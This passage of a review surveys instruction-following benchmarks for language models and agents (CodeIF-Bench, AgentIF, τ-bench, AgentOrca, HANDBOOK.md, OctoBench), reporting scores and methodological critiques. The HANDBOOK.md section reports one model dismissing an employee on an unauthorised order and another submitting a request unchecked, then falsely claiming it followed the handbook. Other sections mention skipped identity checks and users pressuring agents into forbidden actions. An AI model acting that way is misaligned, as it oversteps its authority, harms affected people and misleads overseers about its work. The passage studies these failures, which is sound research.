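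| GPT-4 Turbo | 54.3 | 51.4 | 46.2 | 30.0 | 51.7 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | 61.4 | 47.3 | 50.1 | 29.1 | 33.9 | 10.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.0 | 50.9 | 48.6 | 26.4 | 56.6 | 26.3 |
| Qwen-Coder-Turbo | 47.1 | 40.1 | 32.3 | 17.3 | 28.6 | 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.3 | 45.1 | 47.4 | 28.1 | 39.0 | 17.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 38.6 | 35.4 | 29.3 | 18.1 | 10.2 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 45.7 | 38.2 | 36.9 | 19.3 | 2.7 | 0.6 |
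| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.8 | 40.1 | 36.2 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 51.4 | 44.5 | 43.3 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 8.6 |

On simple tasks, the average fell from 51 percent for the task alone to 24 percent over several turns. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to the added rounds of dialogue, but each round also adds tests.

Adding one instruction to the first message lowered Claude's score from 60.0 to 50.9 percent, or to about 85 percent of its original value. If each of four instructions had the same proportional effect, the score would be 60.0 × 0.85⁴, or about 31 percent, not far above the actual 26.4. The same calculation for all nine models gives an average of 27.5 percent, against an actual 24.1. Most of the decline could therefore come from the added instructions. A fairer test of the conversation's effect would compare it with a single message containing all the same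 instructions.

Moving one instruction from the first message to a second changed much less. The average fell by about 2.5 points, though GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly better. Harada and colleagues also found that performance declined as they added instructions turn by turn, much as it did when they put all the instructions in one prompt.

On the same-file tasks, one extra instruction cut the average from 29 to 11 percent without any conversation. These prompts are far longer and include the two kinds of instruction about existing code. No model solved any of the 13 tasks that need code from several files, which could reflect a problem with the tests as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

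Wang and colleagues also trained two small models on 6,500 examples, each with a single instruction and answer. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's score rose from 38.2 to 43.4 percent with one instruction in the same message, but stayed at about 19 percent over several turns. DeepSeek-Coder-7B showed the same pattern.

### How new edits break old code

A revised version of CodeIF-Bench scores seven models on four separate metrics. IA measures how well a model follows the newest instruction, and CA measures how well it follows all the instructions in the conversation. The instruction forgetting rate (IFR) measures how often the code stops satisfying instructions that it satisfied earlier. IFE measures how efficiently a model satisfies its instructions, so a model that needs more rounds of feedback scores lower.

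The revised version also has static and dynamic conversations. In a static conversation, the next instruction arrives whether or not the model followed the last one. In a dynamic one, the model gets feedback on its failures, including reminders about instructions that it followed earlier and then broke.

Feedback seemed to help the stronger models. On simple tasks, Claude's average CA was 44.5 percent in static conversations and 63.8 percent in dynamic ones, while GPT-4o's averages were 42.5 and 52.4 percent. The Qwen2.5-Coder models improved only slightly or got worse.

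The size of these gains is uncertain because the two settings may not use the same scoring. At the eighth turn of the static same-file tasks, Claude followed 55.0 percent of the new instructions, yet its CA was 0.0. If CA were the share of instructions kept, it would be above zero, because the newest instruction counts toward it. The static scores look like all-or-nothing rates, which are lower than shares. The settings also differ in content, since the dynamic conversations leave out instructions to extend what a function does.

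Claude's forgetting rate rose above 40 percent by rounds 13 and 14 of the simple tasks. The rates of two Qwen models rose and then fell. These models followed fewer new instructions in the first place, so later messages were mostly reminders, and the fall doesn't mean their memory recovered. A low forgetting rate is a good sign only if the model also has a high IA, because a model can't forget an instruction it never followed.

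Wang and colleagues explain that models concentrate on the current instruction and misjudge how much code to change, so they accidentally edit parts that were already correct. "Forgetting" may also be the wrong word for this, because a model could do it while the old instruction is still in its prompt, and perhaps even while it could repeat the instruction if asked.

*FronTalk* (2026) found the same problem in web design. It tested 20 models on building websites through conversation, and they often overwrote features they had built earlier. To reduce this, the researchers had a web agent, a model that operates a browser, try out the site and critique it based on both past and current instructions.

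*CodeMEM* (2026) instead gives the model notes about its earlier changes and updates which code it sees. This raised IA on CodeIF-Bench by 12.2 percent and CA by 11.5 percent compared with supplying the full conversation history. The full history already contains every instruction, so missing information can't be the whole problem. However, some of the gain may come from the better selection of code rather than the notes.

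### MultiCodeIF and its nine categories

MultiCodeIF covers a wider range of constraints and tests repair separately. *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025) introduced the benchmark, which has 2,021 tasks in 14 programming languages and 27 types of constraint in nine categories. The table gives one example from each category and the scores of three of the six models tested.

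| Category | Types | Example | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | DeepSeek-R1 (%) | Qwen3-1.7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface specification | 6 | The function must return a list | 51.7 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Environment | 6 | Use the pandas library | 74.8 | 75.7 | 66.9 |
| Data structure | 3 | The list holds at most 100 elements | 50.3 | 52.7 | 41.8 |
| Algorithm | 3 | Use divide and conquer | 63.0 | 69.7 | 42.4 |
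| Coding style | 5 | Use tabs for indentation | 58.8 | 60.6 | 44.2 |
| Code quality | 1 | Make the code readable | 67.0 | 27.0 | 2.0 |
| Scenario | 1 | Write for a programming contest | 71.7 | 48.3 | 28.3 |
| Code context | 1 | Use a method from the given code | 78.3 | 78.3 | 60.0 |
| Exemplar | 1 | Follow the example code | 75.4 | 69.2 | 33.8 |

An automated pipeline called ConstraGen produced the tasks. GPT-4 Turbo first identified the main programming ideas in each of more than 1,400 samples of open-source code. It then wrote tasks, each based on a sample, its ideas and a constraint from a prepared list. A filter removed tasks worded too similarly to existing ones, and people reviewed the rest. This produced 1,526 tasks with one constraint each. GPT-4 models then created another 495 tasks by adding constraints to some of these, one at a time, up to a total of four per task.

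Programs check 16 of the 27 constraint types, and GPT-4 Turbo judges the other 11. The scores measure only whether the code meets the constraints, not whether it works.

Four of the models had nearly the same overall score, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 63.0 percent, DeepSeek-R1 at 60.4 percent, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 in between. Llama-3.2-3B scored 46.8 percent and Qwen3-1.7B scored 44.8 percent. The models differed most on code quality, which depends entirely on one judge's standard for readable or robust code.

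The paper concludes that models satisfy explicit constraints more than 70 percent of the time but implicit or abstract ones less than 40 percent of the time. Its results don't fit this conclusion well. No model scored above 52 percent on interface specifications, even though a constraint such as a required return type is explicit. GPT-4o scored 81.7 percent on fitting in with existing code, which counts as implicit.

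The paper also reports that success fell from 54.5 percent with one constraint to 18.8 percent with several. These figures are only for GPT-4o on data-structure tasks with one and four constraints, and they count a task as successful only if every constraint is met. The share of individual constraints that GPT-4o met fell less, from 54.5 to 42.4 percent. Each constraint became somewhat harder to meet, but most of the drop in success comes from requiring all four. The model receives all the constraints in a single prompt, so this part of the benchmark doesn't test multi-turn conversation.

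### Repair after feedback

The repair test involves several turns. When a model breaks a constraint, the next prompt contains its previous code, the constraint that code failed, a request for new code and the original task. The model gets up to four repair attempts. The score, IFRepair@k, is the share of tasks in which the code satisfies every constraint after k rounds of repair.

| Rounds of repair | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
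|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| 1 | 71.2 | 70.6 |
| 2 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 83.4 | 78.6 |

Both models improved a lot overall, but they fixed only about 22 percent of their failures in the first round, even though the prompt identified the broken constraint. In the fourth round, Claude fixed about 6 percent of its remaining failures.

Some of the improvement may come from extra attempts rather than from feedback. Only code that failed gets another try, so code that passed keeps its pass, even if it passed because of a judge's mistake. The study has no comparison group that tried again without being told what was wrong, so it can't show how much the feedback helped.

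The test probably can't show whether a repair breaks something else, either. It seems to have used tasks with only one constraint, since the starting scores match the two models' averages on those tasks. In the price example, this would be like checking whether the repaired function handles an empty list but not whether it still ignores missing prices.

### Tests of general conversation

Multi-IF extends IFEval's prompts to three turns. According to *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn research, Multi-IF has 4,501 conversations in eight languages. As in IFEval, programs can check the instructions, but these mostly concern style and format, so the benchmark is narrow.

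*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses situations that require more interpretation. Its 273 conversations average five turns, and only the reply to the last message is scored. Of these conversations, 69 test instruction retention. In one, a user planning a children's film festival says at the start never to recommend films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. Much later, the user asks for historical films without mentioning ratings.

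Another 41 conversations test versioned editing. The user revises a document or a plan several times and then returns to an earlier version, so the model has to work out which version the user means. The remaining conversations test whether the model uses personal details the user mentioned earlier, such as a girlfriend's nut allergy, and whether it stands by what it said before.

A judge model answers one yes-or-no question about each final reply. Its answers matched those of human raters about 94 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when the judge read the whole conversation and applied general pass-or-fail criteria for that type of test.

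Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall score, 41.4 percent. It scored 58.6 percent on instruction retention, compared with 14.3 percent for GPT-4o, while o1-preview had the highest score on versioned editing, 39.0 percent. The researchers kept only conversations in which at least three of six leading models failed, so these models' failure rates are higher than they would be in ordinary conversations. The models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models perform.

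The more recent *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads up to three of IFBench's constraints over conversations of 4 to 10 user turns. The best of 14 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, satisfied every constraint in 48.4 percent of the conversations. The average was 25.1 percent, even though GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6, the models that helped build the benchmark, produced at least one satisfactory final reply for every conversation.

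Conversation length made no clear difference to how often models followed instructions. They followed constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final reply. The rate at which models met every constraint fell from 33.4 percent with one constraint to 12.5 percent with three, but the rate at which they met individual constraints hardly changed. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also found no trend with the number of turns.

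Results may differ in much longer conversations. Xu and colleagues cite SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations, in which accuracy falls as the conversation gets longer, especially when users keep adding constraints. People may find this kind of task easier than models do. In *MMMT-IF* (2024), which combines text and images, human raters writing reference answers followed an average of 94 percent of the instructions at each turn. That score isn't directly comparable with ComplexIF's because the instructions are different.

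### Code that changes and users who react

In most of these general conversations, each reply is a new piece of text. A later list of film recommendations doesn't replace an earlier one, and a rule about age ratings applies to each list separately. In a programming conversation, the model usually revises the same program, so a benchmark can rerun the tests from turn 2 after turns 3, 4 and 5 and find which edit broke the function. *FronTalk* does something similar for websites, using a web agent that operates the site as a visitor would.

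This also explains why ComplexIF's results don't rule out forgetting in code. Another model wrote the earlier replies, which are fixed. The tested model writes only the last reply, so it never has to preserve its own work through a series of edits. The earlier replies may also help it by showing what a constraint looks like in practice.

Fixed conversations are cheaper to run than live ones, and researchers can run all the turns at once. The live version of *ConvCodeWorld* (2025), a benchmark of coding with feedback, needs a language model to comment on each new program. Its fixed version uses recorded conversations with a reference model, and the tested model has to improve the reference model's code. But the fixed version can't show whether a model would recover from its own early mistake, because the reference model wrote the earlier code.

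In CodeIF-Bench's static conversations, the model builds on its own code, but each user message is fixed in advance. A real user would probably clarify a misunderstood instruction before asking for anything else. The benchmark's dynamic conversations are closer to this because they remind the model of its failures, though only those the tests detect. FronTalk's simulated user goes further by adapting each planned request to the conversation so far.

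Real users also differ from each other. In *Talk2Code*, Yang, Xie and colleagues criticize existing benchmarks for neglecting this diversity. Faced with the same bug, an experienced developer might name the line that causes the crash, while a beginner might say only that the program doesn't work, which makes the repair harder.

Users also change their minds. The user in the price example might see the function return 0 for an empty list and decide that this is more convenient than an error. A script that still tests for the ValueError would then record a broken instruction at every later turn.

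## Long system prompts, conditions and tool rules

A deployed agent gets many of its requirements at once, in its system prompt, rather than one after another from a user, as in the multi-turn tests. Qi and colleagues built AgentIF to test how well models follow such prompts.

Forty of the benchmark's 50 system prompts come from GitHub, including those of the coding tool Cursor and the general-purpose agent Manus. The other ten come from agents in industrial use. None of the prompts included user messages, so GPT-4o wrote about 20 for each agent. The researchers removed near-duplicates and had people rewrite the rest, which left 707 instructions, or about 14 per agent. Instructions for the same agent share a system prompt and so share many constraints, which makes the benchmark less varied than its size suggests. GPT-4o then listed the constraints in each instruction, and people checked the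 list. There are 8,415 constraints in total, an average of 11.9 per instruction.

AgentIF classifies each constraint by its subject. Formatting constraints cover the layout of the output, semantic constraints cover its content and tone, and tool constraints cover which tools the model may use and how. It also classifies each constraint by whether the prompt states it plainly, attaches a condition to it or conveys it through an example.

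An invented instruction, based on sample constraints from Qi and colleagues, shows how the two classifications combine. The system prompt sets up an assistant that summarizes research papers, and the user asks for a summary of one file.

| Requirement in the prompt | Subject | How the prompt conveys it |
|---|---|---|
| The abstract has at least 100 words | Formatting | Plainly |
| A child could understand the language | Semantic | Plainly |
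| Don't use the internet | Tool | Plainly |
| If the output exceeds 100 words, include the word "paper" | Semantic | With a condition |
| The sample answer is in JSON | Formatting | Through an example |

The condition in the fourth row depends on the model's output. A 100-word abstract plus any other text triggers it, so the first rule nearly always makes the fourth apply. Other conditions depend on the user's message. AgentIF also counts a rule as conditional if it clearly applies only to some replies, even without the word "if" in the prompt. Real AgentIF instructions average more than twice as many constraints as this example.

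### How early-2025 models did

Qi and colleagues tested 15 models released up to early 2025. The table covers seven of them and shows the percentage of constraints each one followed and its all-or-nothing rate.

| Model | All constraints | All-or-nothing | Formatting | Semantic | Tool | Plain | Conditional | By example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8 | 26.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 43.2 | 59.8 | 37.5 | 80.8 |
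| GPT-4o | 58.5 | 26.4 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 43.2 | 58.0 | 35.1 | 80.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 58.1 | 27.2 | 61.4 | 59.4 | 43.2 | 57.5 | 35.6 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 61.4 | 58.9 | 44.4 | 56.1 | 41.4 | 87.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.6 | 24.9 | 61.5 | 56.0 | 43.3 | 57.3 | 36.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6 | 19.9 | 55.6 | 54.8 | 43.5 | 53.5 | 36.6 | 71.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.8 | 11.5 | 47.0 | 48.6 | 39.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 53.8 |

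o1-mini had the best per-constraint rate, at 59.8 percent, and QwQ-32B had the best all-or-nothing rate, at 27.2 percent. GPT-4o did much worse here than on IFEval, but the two benchmarks differ in too many ways to say which difference caused the drop.

All 15 models did best on constraints that the prompt conveyed through examples, probably because a model can copy a layout without working out a rule. Qi and colleagues offer only thin evidence for their conclusion that models which reason before answering generally do better. DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason first, by only 1.2 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reason like R1 scored 55.0 percent, below the ordinary version's 56.3 percent.

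These models are now old, and later AgentIF results include little about the leading ones. *Instructions are all you need* (2025), for example, uses the benchmark to test a training method on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. (*AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) is a separate benchmark, which tests whole agent products such as Manus on everyday tasks.)

ComplexConstraints, a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, tests models on similar rules, using professional instructions with conditional and interdependent constraints. In November 2026, the leaderboard page for Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, which also covers the company's other benchmarks, listed GPT-6 Astra first on ComplexConstraints at 70.8 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 70.3 percent. The prompts and scoring differ from AgentIF's, so these scores don't measure progress since 2025, but they suggest that current models still have trouble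 with such rules.

### Are conditional rules harder to follow?

GPT-4o followed 58.0 percent of AgentIF's plain constraints and 35.1 percent of its conditional ones. The model may have failed to notice when a condition was met, or the conditional constraints may have been harder to follow even when it did notice.

Qi and colleagues tried to separate these causes. They took the conditional constraints that four models had broken, deleted each condition so that the constraint always applied, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model then followed the constraint, they attributed the original failure to a misjudged condition. Misjudged conditions accounted for more than 30 percent of the failures.

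Most of the failures were therefore unrelated to the condition, but the condition could still explain most of the gap between conditional and plain constraints. GPT-4o broke 64.9 percent of its conditional constraints. Fixing 30 percent of those failures would raise its success rate from 35.1 to about 54.6 percent, close to its 58.0 percent on plain constraints.

The experiment did not include a control in which the models tried again with slightly different wording, which might have fixed some failures by itself. It also relied on GPT-4o to judge whether each condition had been met. If GPT-4o wrongly decided that a condition applied, a model that had correctly ignored the rule would be marked as failing. If the model then followed the unconditional version, it would appear to have misjudged the condition.

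AgentIF also misses the opposite mistake, following a conditional rule when its condition isn't met, because it leaves such cases out of the score. This may be why conditional constraints have so little effect on the overall results. Qi and colleagues put conditional constraints' share of real-world use at about 42.6 percent, but judging by the scores of the 15 models, they account for only about a tenth of AgentIF's verdicts.

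*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by wording the same rule in two ways. The rule required coding agents to mark every function they added or modified. Claude Opus 5 complied in 78.0 percent of sessions when the rule was a direct command, but in 64.2 percent when it began with "If you add or modify". The condition took almost no judgment, since both versions apply to the same functions. The study used only one sentence for each style, so another conditional sentence might have done better.

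In Harness-IF, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that 12 models followed 79.7 percent of conditional rules and 76.0 percent of flat commands and bans. But the conditional and flat rules also differed in content. For example, a conditional rule to validate a configuration file after changing it may be easier to follow than a flat command about the format of every message, because a programmer would validate the file anyway.

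The results are compatible if adding a condition makes a rule somewhat harder to follow, but the rule's content affects the difficulty more. Developers should probably state rules without conditions when they can, but they have little reason to expect a repository's conditional rules to be the ones an agent breaks most often.

### Very long prompts and rules about other rules

AgentIF scores generally fell as instructions got longer and as they contained more constraints. When instructions exceeded 6,000 words, every model's rate of satisfying all the constraints was close to zero. Qi and colleagues recommend avoiding such long instructions and splitting the work into smaller tasks.

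That may be good advice, but the results don't show that length caused the failures. Qi and colleagues sorted existing instructions into groups and didn't vary length and the number of constraints independently. Longer prompts tend to contain more constraints, and each one is another way to fail under all-or-nothing scoring. The longest prompts may also come from a few agents with unusually difficult tasks. Vasileva did vary the number of constraints, but only in short writing tasks. A test of length would have to add irrelevant text while keeping the constraints the same.

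About a quarter of AgentIF's instructions contain what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints, which are rules about other rules. These can add detail to another constraint, set priorities among several, or select one for the model to follow instead of the others. For example, a prompt might contain five rules for formatting a report, followed by a rule that a user who asks for a single number should get only the number.

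Models generally did worst on selection. Qi and colleagues suggest that the selection rule conflicts with the original rules and confuses the model. Selection rules also create the same scoring problem as priorities do in ANCHOR, because a correct reply contains only the number and so breaks the five formatting rules.

### Tool rules without any tools

Every model scored lower on tool constraints than on the other two subjects. Qi and colleagues examined 50 tool errors from each of four models. The most common were using a forbidden tool and failing to use a required one. Others involved wrong tool names or parameters, the values a model passes to a tool. Models that reason before answering skipped required tools more often, perhaps because they relied on their existing knowledge.

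All 15 models have tool scores between 39.8 and 45.7 percent, even though the models range from Mistral 7B to DeepSeek-R1. If these scores mainly measured skill with tools, the stronger models should have a bigger lead.

The test's design may be part of the reason. AgentIF gives each model the system prompt and the user's message and collects one reply, without running the agent. The checking programs process only the text of that reply. In the invented example, a sensible assistant would first call a tool to read the file and wait for the result. A checker given only this first step would find no abstract and report a broken length rule. A model that made up an abstract without opening the file could pass more of the checks.

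A single reply also can't show whether an agent still follows a rule after 30 tool calls, or how it reacts when a tool returns an error. AgentIF is therefore better evidence of how models respond to long prompts than of how agents behave.

Constraints in system prompts cause failures in running agents. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training two coding models by reinforcement learning. Without specific instruction-following training, the model earned no reward on more than half of the agentic tasks because it broke a system-prompt constraint before its code was scored. Adding generated rules to the system prompts of the training tasks improved both compliance and the share of coding problems solved.

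### Serving customers under a written policy

*τ-bench* (2024) tests an agent that handles customer service for a shop or an airline and has a written policy to follow. Another language model plays the customer, using a private description of what the customer wants. The agent can read and change the company's database only by calling tools.

According to *CAST* (2026), a paper on training agents, the shop has 115 tasks, 15 tools and 1,000 orders, while the airline has 50 tasks, 13 tools and 2,000 reservations. About half of the tools can change the database. Some enforce the policy, for instance by rejecting a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, while others rely on the agent to follow it. For example, the airline's baggage allowance depends on membership status and cabin class, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters.

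At the end of a conversation, a program checks whether the database is in the correct state, and the score also depends on what the agent told the customer. The usual measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. It is much stricter than pass@k, which requires only one success. An agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time has a 99.8 percent chance of at least one success in four attempts, but a 41 percent chance of four successes.

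An agent can leave the database in the correct state without following the policy. Suppose a shop's policy requires the agent to verify the customer's identity and get explicit confirmation before issuing a return. If a genuine customer wants to return a lamp and the agent skips both steps, the database can still end up correct.

| What the agent does | Final database | The two rules |
|---|---|---|
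| Verifies identity, gets confirmation, returns the lamp | Correct | Both kept |
| Returns the lamp without getting confirmation | Correct | One broken |
| Returns the lamp without verifying identity | Correct | One broken |
| Verifies identity, gets confirmation, returns the wrong item | Wrong | Both kept |

*τ-bench* acknowledges this limit and gives the example of a return made without confirmation. But the database check needs no judge model, and it catches mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule about.

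*Willful Disobedience* (2026) used a tool called AgentPex to check individual rules in recorded runs of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had similar outcome scores but broke different rules. Claude wrote to the customer while making a tool call 449 times, GPT-4.1 did so 29 times and o4-mini never did. Only o4-mini changed accounts without verifying the customer's identity, which it did seven times. A count of violations would make o4-mini look far better than Claude, but most companies would worry more about the seven skipped identity checks.

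### The successors to τ-bench

τ²-bench added telephone support, in which the customer also has tools. The agent may have to talk the customer through changing a setting on the phone, because it can't do so itself. *τ-Voice* (2026) turned 278 of the τ²-bench tasks into spoken conversations.

The original tasks have needed many repairs. According to *MAD-OPD* (2026), the latest release of τ²-bench contains more than 75 fixes to the shop and airline tasks, and new voice and banking tests. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) had three judge models assess a later version, τ³-bench, on points such as whether the expected behavior agreed with the policy. Their scores averaged a perfect 1.00 for the airline tasks and 0.92 for the shop tasks. However, *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are impossible or have more than one right answer,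 and that the benchmark's way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. *MAD-OPD* used Claude Opus 4.6, and a different model might explain the customer's problem more clearly or give up sooner. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a report on training an open model, warns that its τ²-bench scores come from a rebuilt harness rather than the original. τ²-bench scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same release, simulated customer and harness.

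### Three checks on every action

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks both the final database and how the agent reached it. Its 663 tasks cover banking, healthcare, a library, an online market and a department of motor vehicles. Each rule is written both in plain language, which the agent reads, and as code, which determines the right outcome.

In one task, a user wants to schedule a driving test. The agent may do so only if the user is old enough and eligible for the test and the requested time is valid. Li and colleagues create several versions of such tasks by changing which conditions hold, so in some of them the right response is to refuse. A run has to pass three checks:

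- **Constraints:** the agent takes no action whose conditions aren't met.
- **Database:** the final state matches the one that the coded rules produce.
- **Order:** the agent makes every required verification before it acts.

The third check catches lucky guesses. Suppose the user is too young and the agent refuses the request without looking up the user's age. The database is correct because nothing should have changed, and the agent took no forbidden action. The agent still fails this check because it would have refused an eligible user in the same way.

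Skipped or misordered steps were the most common error, followed by wrong decisions about whether an action was allowed. Database mismatches came third, partly because some actions don't change the database. A benchmark that checked only the database would have missed many failures.

GPT-4o passed 69.1 percent of the tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 49.2 percent and Llama 3.1 70B 31.1 percent. On the healthcare tasks, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before it acts, passed 91.5 percent and GPT-4o passed 73.9 percent. Every model's pass rate except GPT-4o's fell as the number of constraints on an action rose. In a separate healthcare test, a simulated user repeatedly tried to persuade the agent to take forbidden actions. This cut GPT-4o's score from 81.7 to 53.0 percent and Claude's from 51.2 to 25.6 percent.

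Li and colleagues also came close to the missing test of prompt length by running the same tasks twice, once with all of a domain's tools and rules in the prompt and once with only the relevant ones. All the models except GPT-4o did significantly worse with the full set. The relevant constraints were the same both times, so the irrelevant material must have made them harder to find or apply.

A revised version, *SOPBench* (2025), has more than 900 tasks in seven domains. Reasoning models such as o4-mini again did best, and other strong models passed 30 to 50 percent of the tasks.

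### Handbooks of up to 124 pages

All the tasks in a τ-bench domain share a policy of a few pages, so a model that has trained on similar tasks might know the rules without reading them. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus et al., 2026) gives the agent a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages, with rules that change for every task. The 65 tasks come from finance, human resources, insurance, logistics and medical billing. The agent works alone, using files, email, chat, calendars and other office tools, and has to find the relevant rules itself.

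As in τ-bench, programs inspect the final state, but here that state includes every email, ticket and calendar entry. The programs can therefore check for forbidden actions as well as required ones, and 28 percent of the 824 criteria cover what the agent must not do. In one task, the agent must schedule three exit interviews in a calendar that already has 283 events. The final calendar must have exactly 286, so an agent that adds the right interviews but also deletes an old meeting fails.

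A run passes only if it meets every criterion, and there are 12.7 on average. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 did best of 30 model configurations, passing 36.2 percent of its runs. Many failures were narrow. Allowing one missed criterion would have raised Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate from 21.9 to about 46 percent, though Panavas and colleagues point out that the missed criterion was often an important control, such as a required approval.

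Scores have risen quickly since then. In November, Surge AI listed these leaders:

| Model | Runs that met every criterion (%) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 44.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6 |

In one of the serious failures from July, a vice president emails the agent an order to dismiss an employee immediately, but the handbook allows only two named people to authorize a dismissal, and the vice president isn't one of them. GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every run that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one run it searched for an authorization from the two named people, found none and went ahead anyway. It had already found the right rule, so a longer search through the handbook wouldn't have helped.

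In another task, the handbook forbids submitting an insurance request with a lab result more than six months old. The result in the file was one day too old. Gemini 3.5 Flash submitted the request without opening the lab report, then stated that it had followed the handbook strictly. A check of the final state could catch this failure because the request should not have been submitted. If the result had been a day newer, submitting the request would have been correct, and the same check couldn't have detected that the model hadn't opened the report.

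## Rules from several sources in one coding agent

A coding agent gets rules from several people who may not know about each other, rather than from one employer's handbook. Ding and colleagues built OctoBench to test whether an agent follows all of these rules, which they divide into seven sources. For each source, the table shows who usually writes the rules, examples adapted from the dataset card for *OctoCodingBench* (the public release), and how many of OctoBench's 217 tasks include that source.

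| Source | Usual author | Example | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The harness's maker or the developer who deploys it | Use English only | 217 |
| System reminders, which the harness adds during a run | The harness's maker | Don't reveal the system prompt | 158 |
| User messages | The user | Change to a different approach | 217 |
| Project files, such as CLAUDE.md | The project's maintainers | Use camelCase for names | 117 |
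| Skill files | The skill's author | Use this skill for this type of task | 48 |
| Memory | The user or the agent, in earlier sessions | Continue from the recorded progress | 32 |
| Tool schemas, which define how to call each tool | The tool's author | Give valid parameters | 197 |

Users can't normally see the reminders or the tool schemas, so an agent may be following rules that its user has never read. It may also be following rules it wrote itself. Claude Code writes notes based on a user's corrections and preferences, and according to Anthropic it loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every session. Anthropic's documentation describes these notes and CLAUDE.md as context rather than enforced settings. To be sure of blocking an action, a developer needs a hook, which is a check that the harness runs before the agent uses a tool.

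Rules from different authors can appear in the same part of the prompt. According to Anthropic's support site, Claude Code delivers CLAUDE.md in a user message right after the system prompt, so a maintainer's rule arrives in the same kind of message as the user's request. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code introduces the file with "These instructions OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex also puts its project file in a user message, but without that emphasis.

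### Checklists from recorded runs

OctoBench appeared at ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference. It has 34 environments, each a self-contained copy of a software project for an agent to work in. Annotators wrote 72 tasks, which a language model expanded to 217. Each task focuses on one source of rules: 60 on project files, 55 on system prompts, 46 on skills, 29 on memory and 27 on user messages. For the system-prompt tasks, the annotators chose rules that agents often break and wrote requests that would tempt an agent to break them, so scores are probably lower than they would be in ordinary use.

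A complete checklist is hard to write from the task alone, because the harness adds text during a run and some rules apply only after the agent does something. Ding and colleagues therefore ran a reference agent, based on GPT-5.1, 16 times on each task and recorded each run in full. GPT-5.1 then proposed yes-or-no checks from each recording and merged each task's 16 lists into one. People helped review the merged checklists. In an audit of a sample, more than 95 percent of the checks were clear, rested on explicit evidence and didn't conflict with or repeat other checks. The final checklists have 7,098 items, or about 33 per task. They may still miss rules that never came up in the reference agent's runs.

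The researchers ran eight other models three times on each task, in one of three harnesses: Claude Code, Kilo or Droid. A program between the harness and the model logged every request and response, including the reminders that users can't see. Three judge models then marked each trajectory against the checklist, and the published scores are averages over the three judges.

About 79 percent of OctoBench's checks cover formats, styles and policies. Most of the others test whether the agent completed the task, for example by writing the required code or explaining it correctly. The scores therefore mix compliance with task completion. Ding and colleagues describe a gap between solving tasks and following rules, but they would need a separate score for working code to measure it.

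### Eight models in three harnesses

The first two columns of results cover all the tasks. The last three give the all-or-nothing rate in each harness.

| Model | Per-constraint (%) | All-or-nothing (%) | Claude Code (%) | Kilo (%) | Droid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.6 | 28.1 | 28.4 | 20.0 | 40.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 83.9 | 18.2 | 18.6 | 16.5 | 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9 | 14.7 | 14.8 | 15.2 | 12.0 |
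| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.1 | 14.7 | 16.7 | 4.4 | 7.8 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 80.1 | 13.0 | 14.4 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| GLM-4.6 | 80.4 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 7.7 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 80.3 | 9.8 | 11.0 | 4.5 | 3.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 79.8 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 3.7 | 5.2 |

Per-constraint rates ranged from 79.8 to 85.6 percent, and all-or-nothing rates from 9.7 to 28.1 percent. A large gap between the two is expected because each task has about 33 checks.

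Claude Sonnet 4.5's all-or-nothing rate was 16.7 percent in Claude Code and 4.4 percent in Kilo, although its per-constraint rate was about 81 percent in both. Claude Opus 4.5 did best in Droid. Ding and colleagues conclude that some models' compliance doesn't transfer well from one harness to another.

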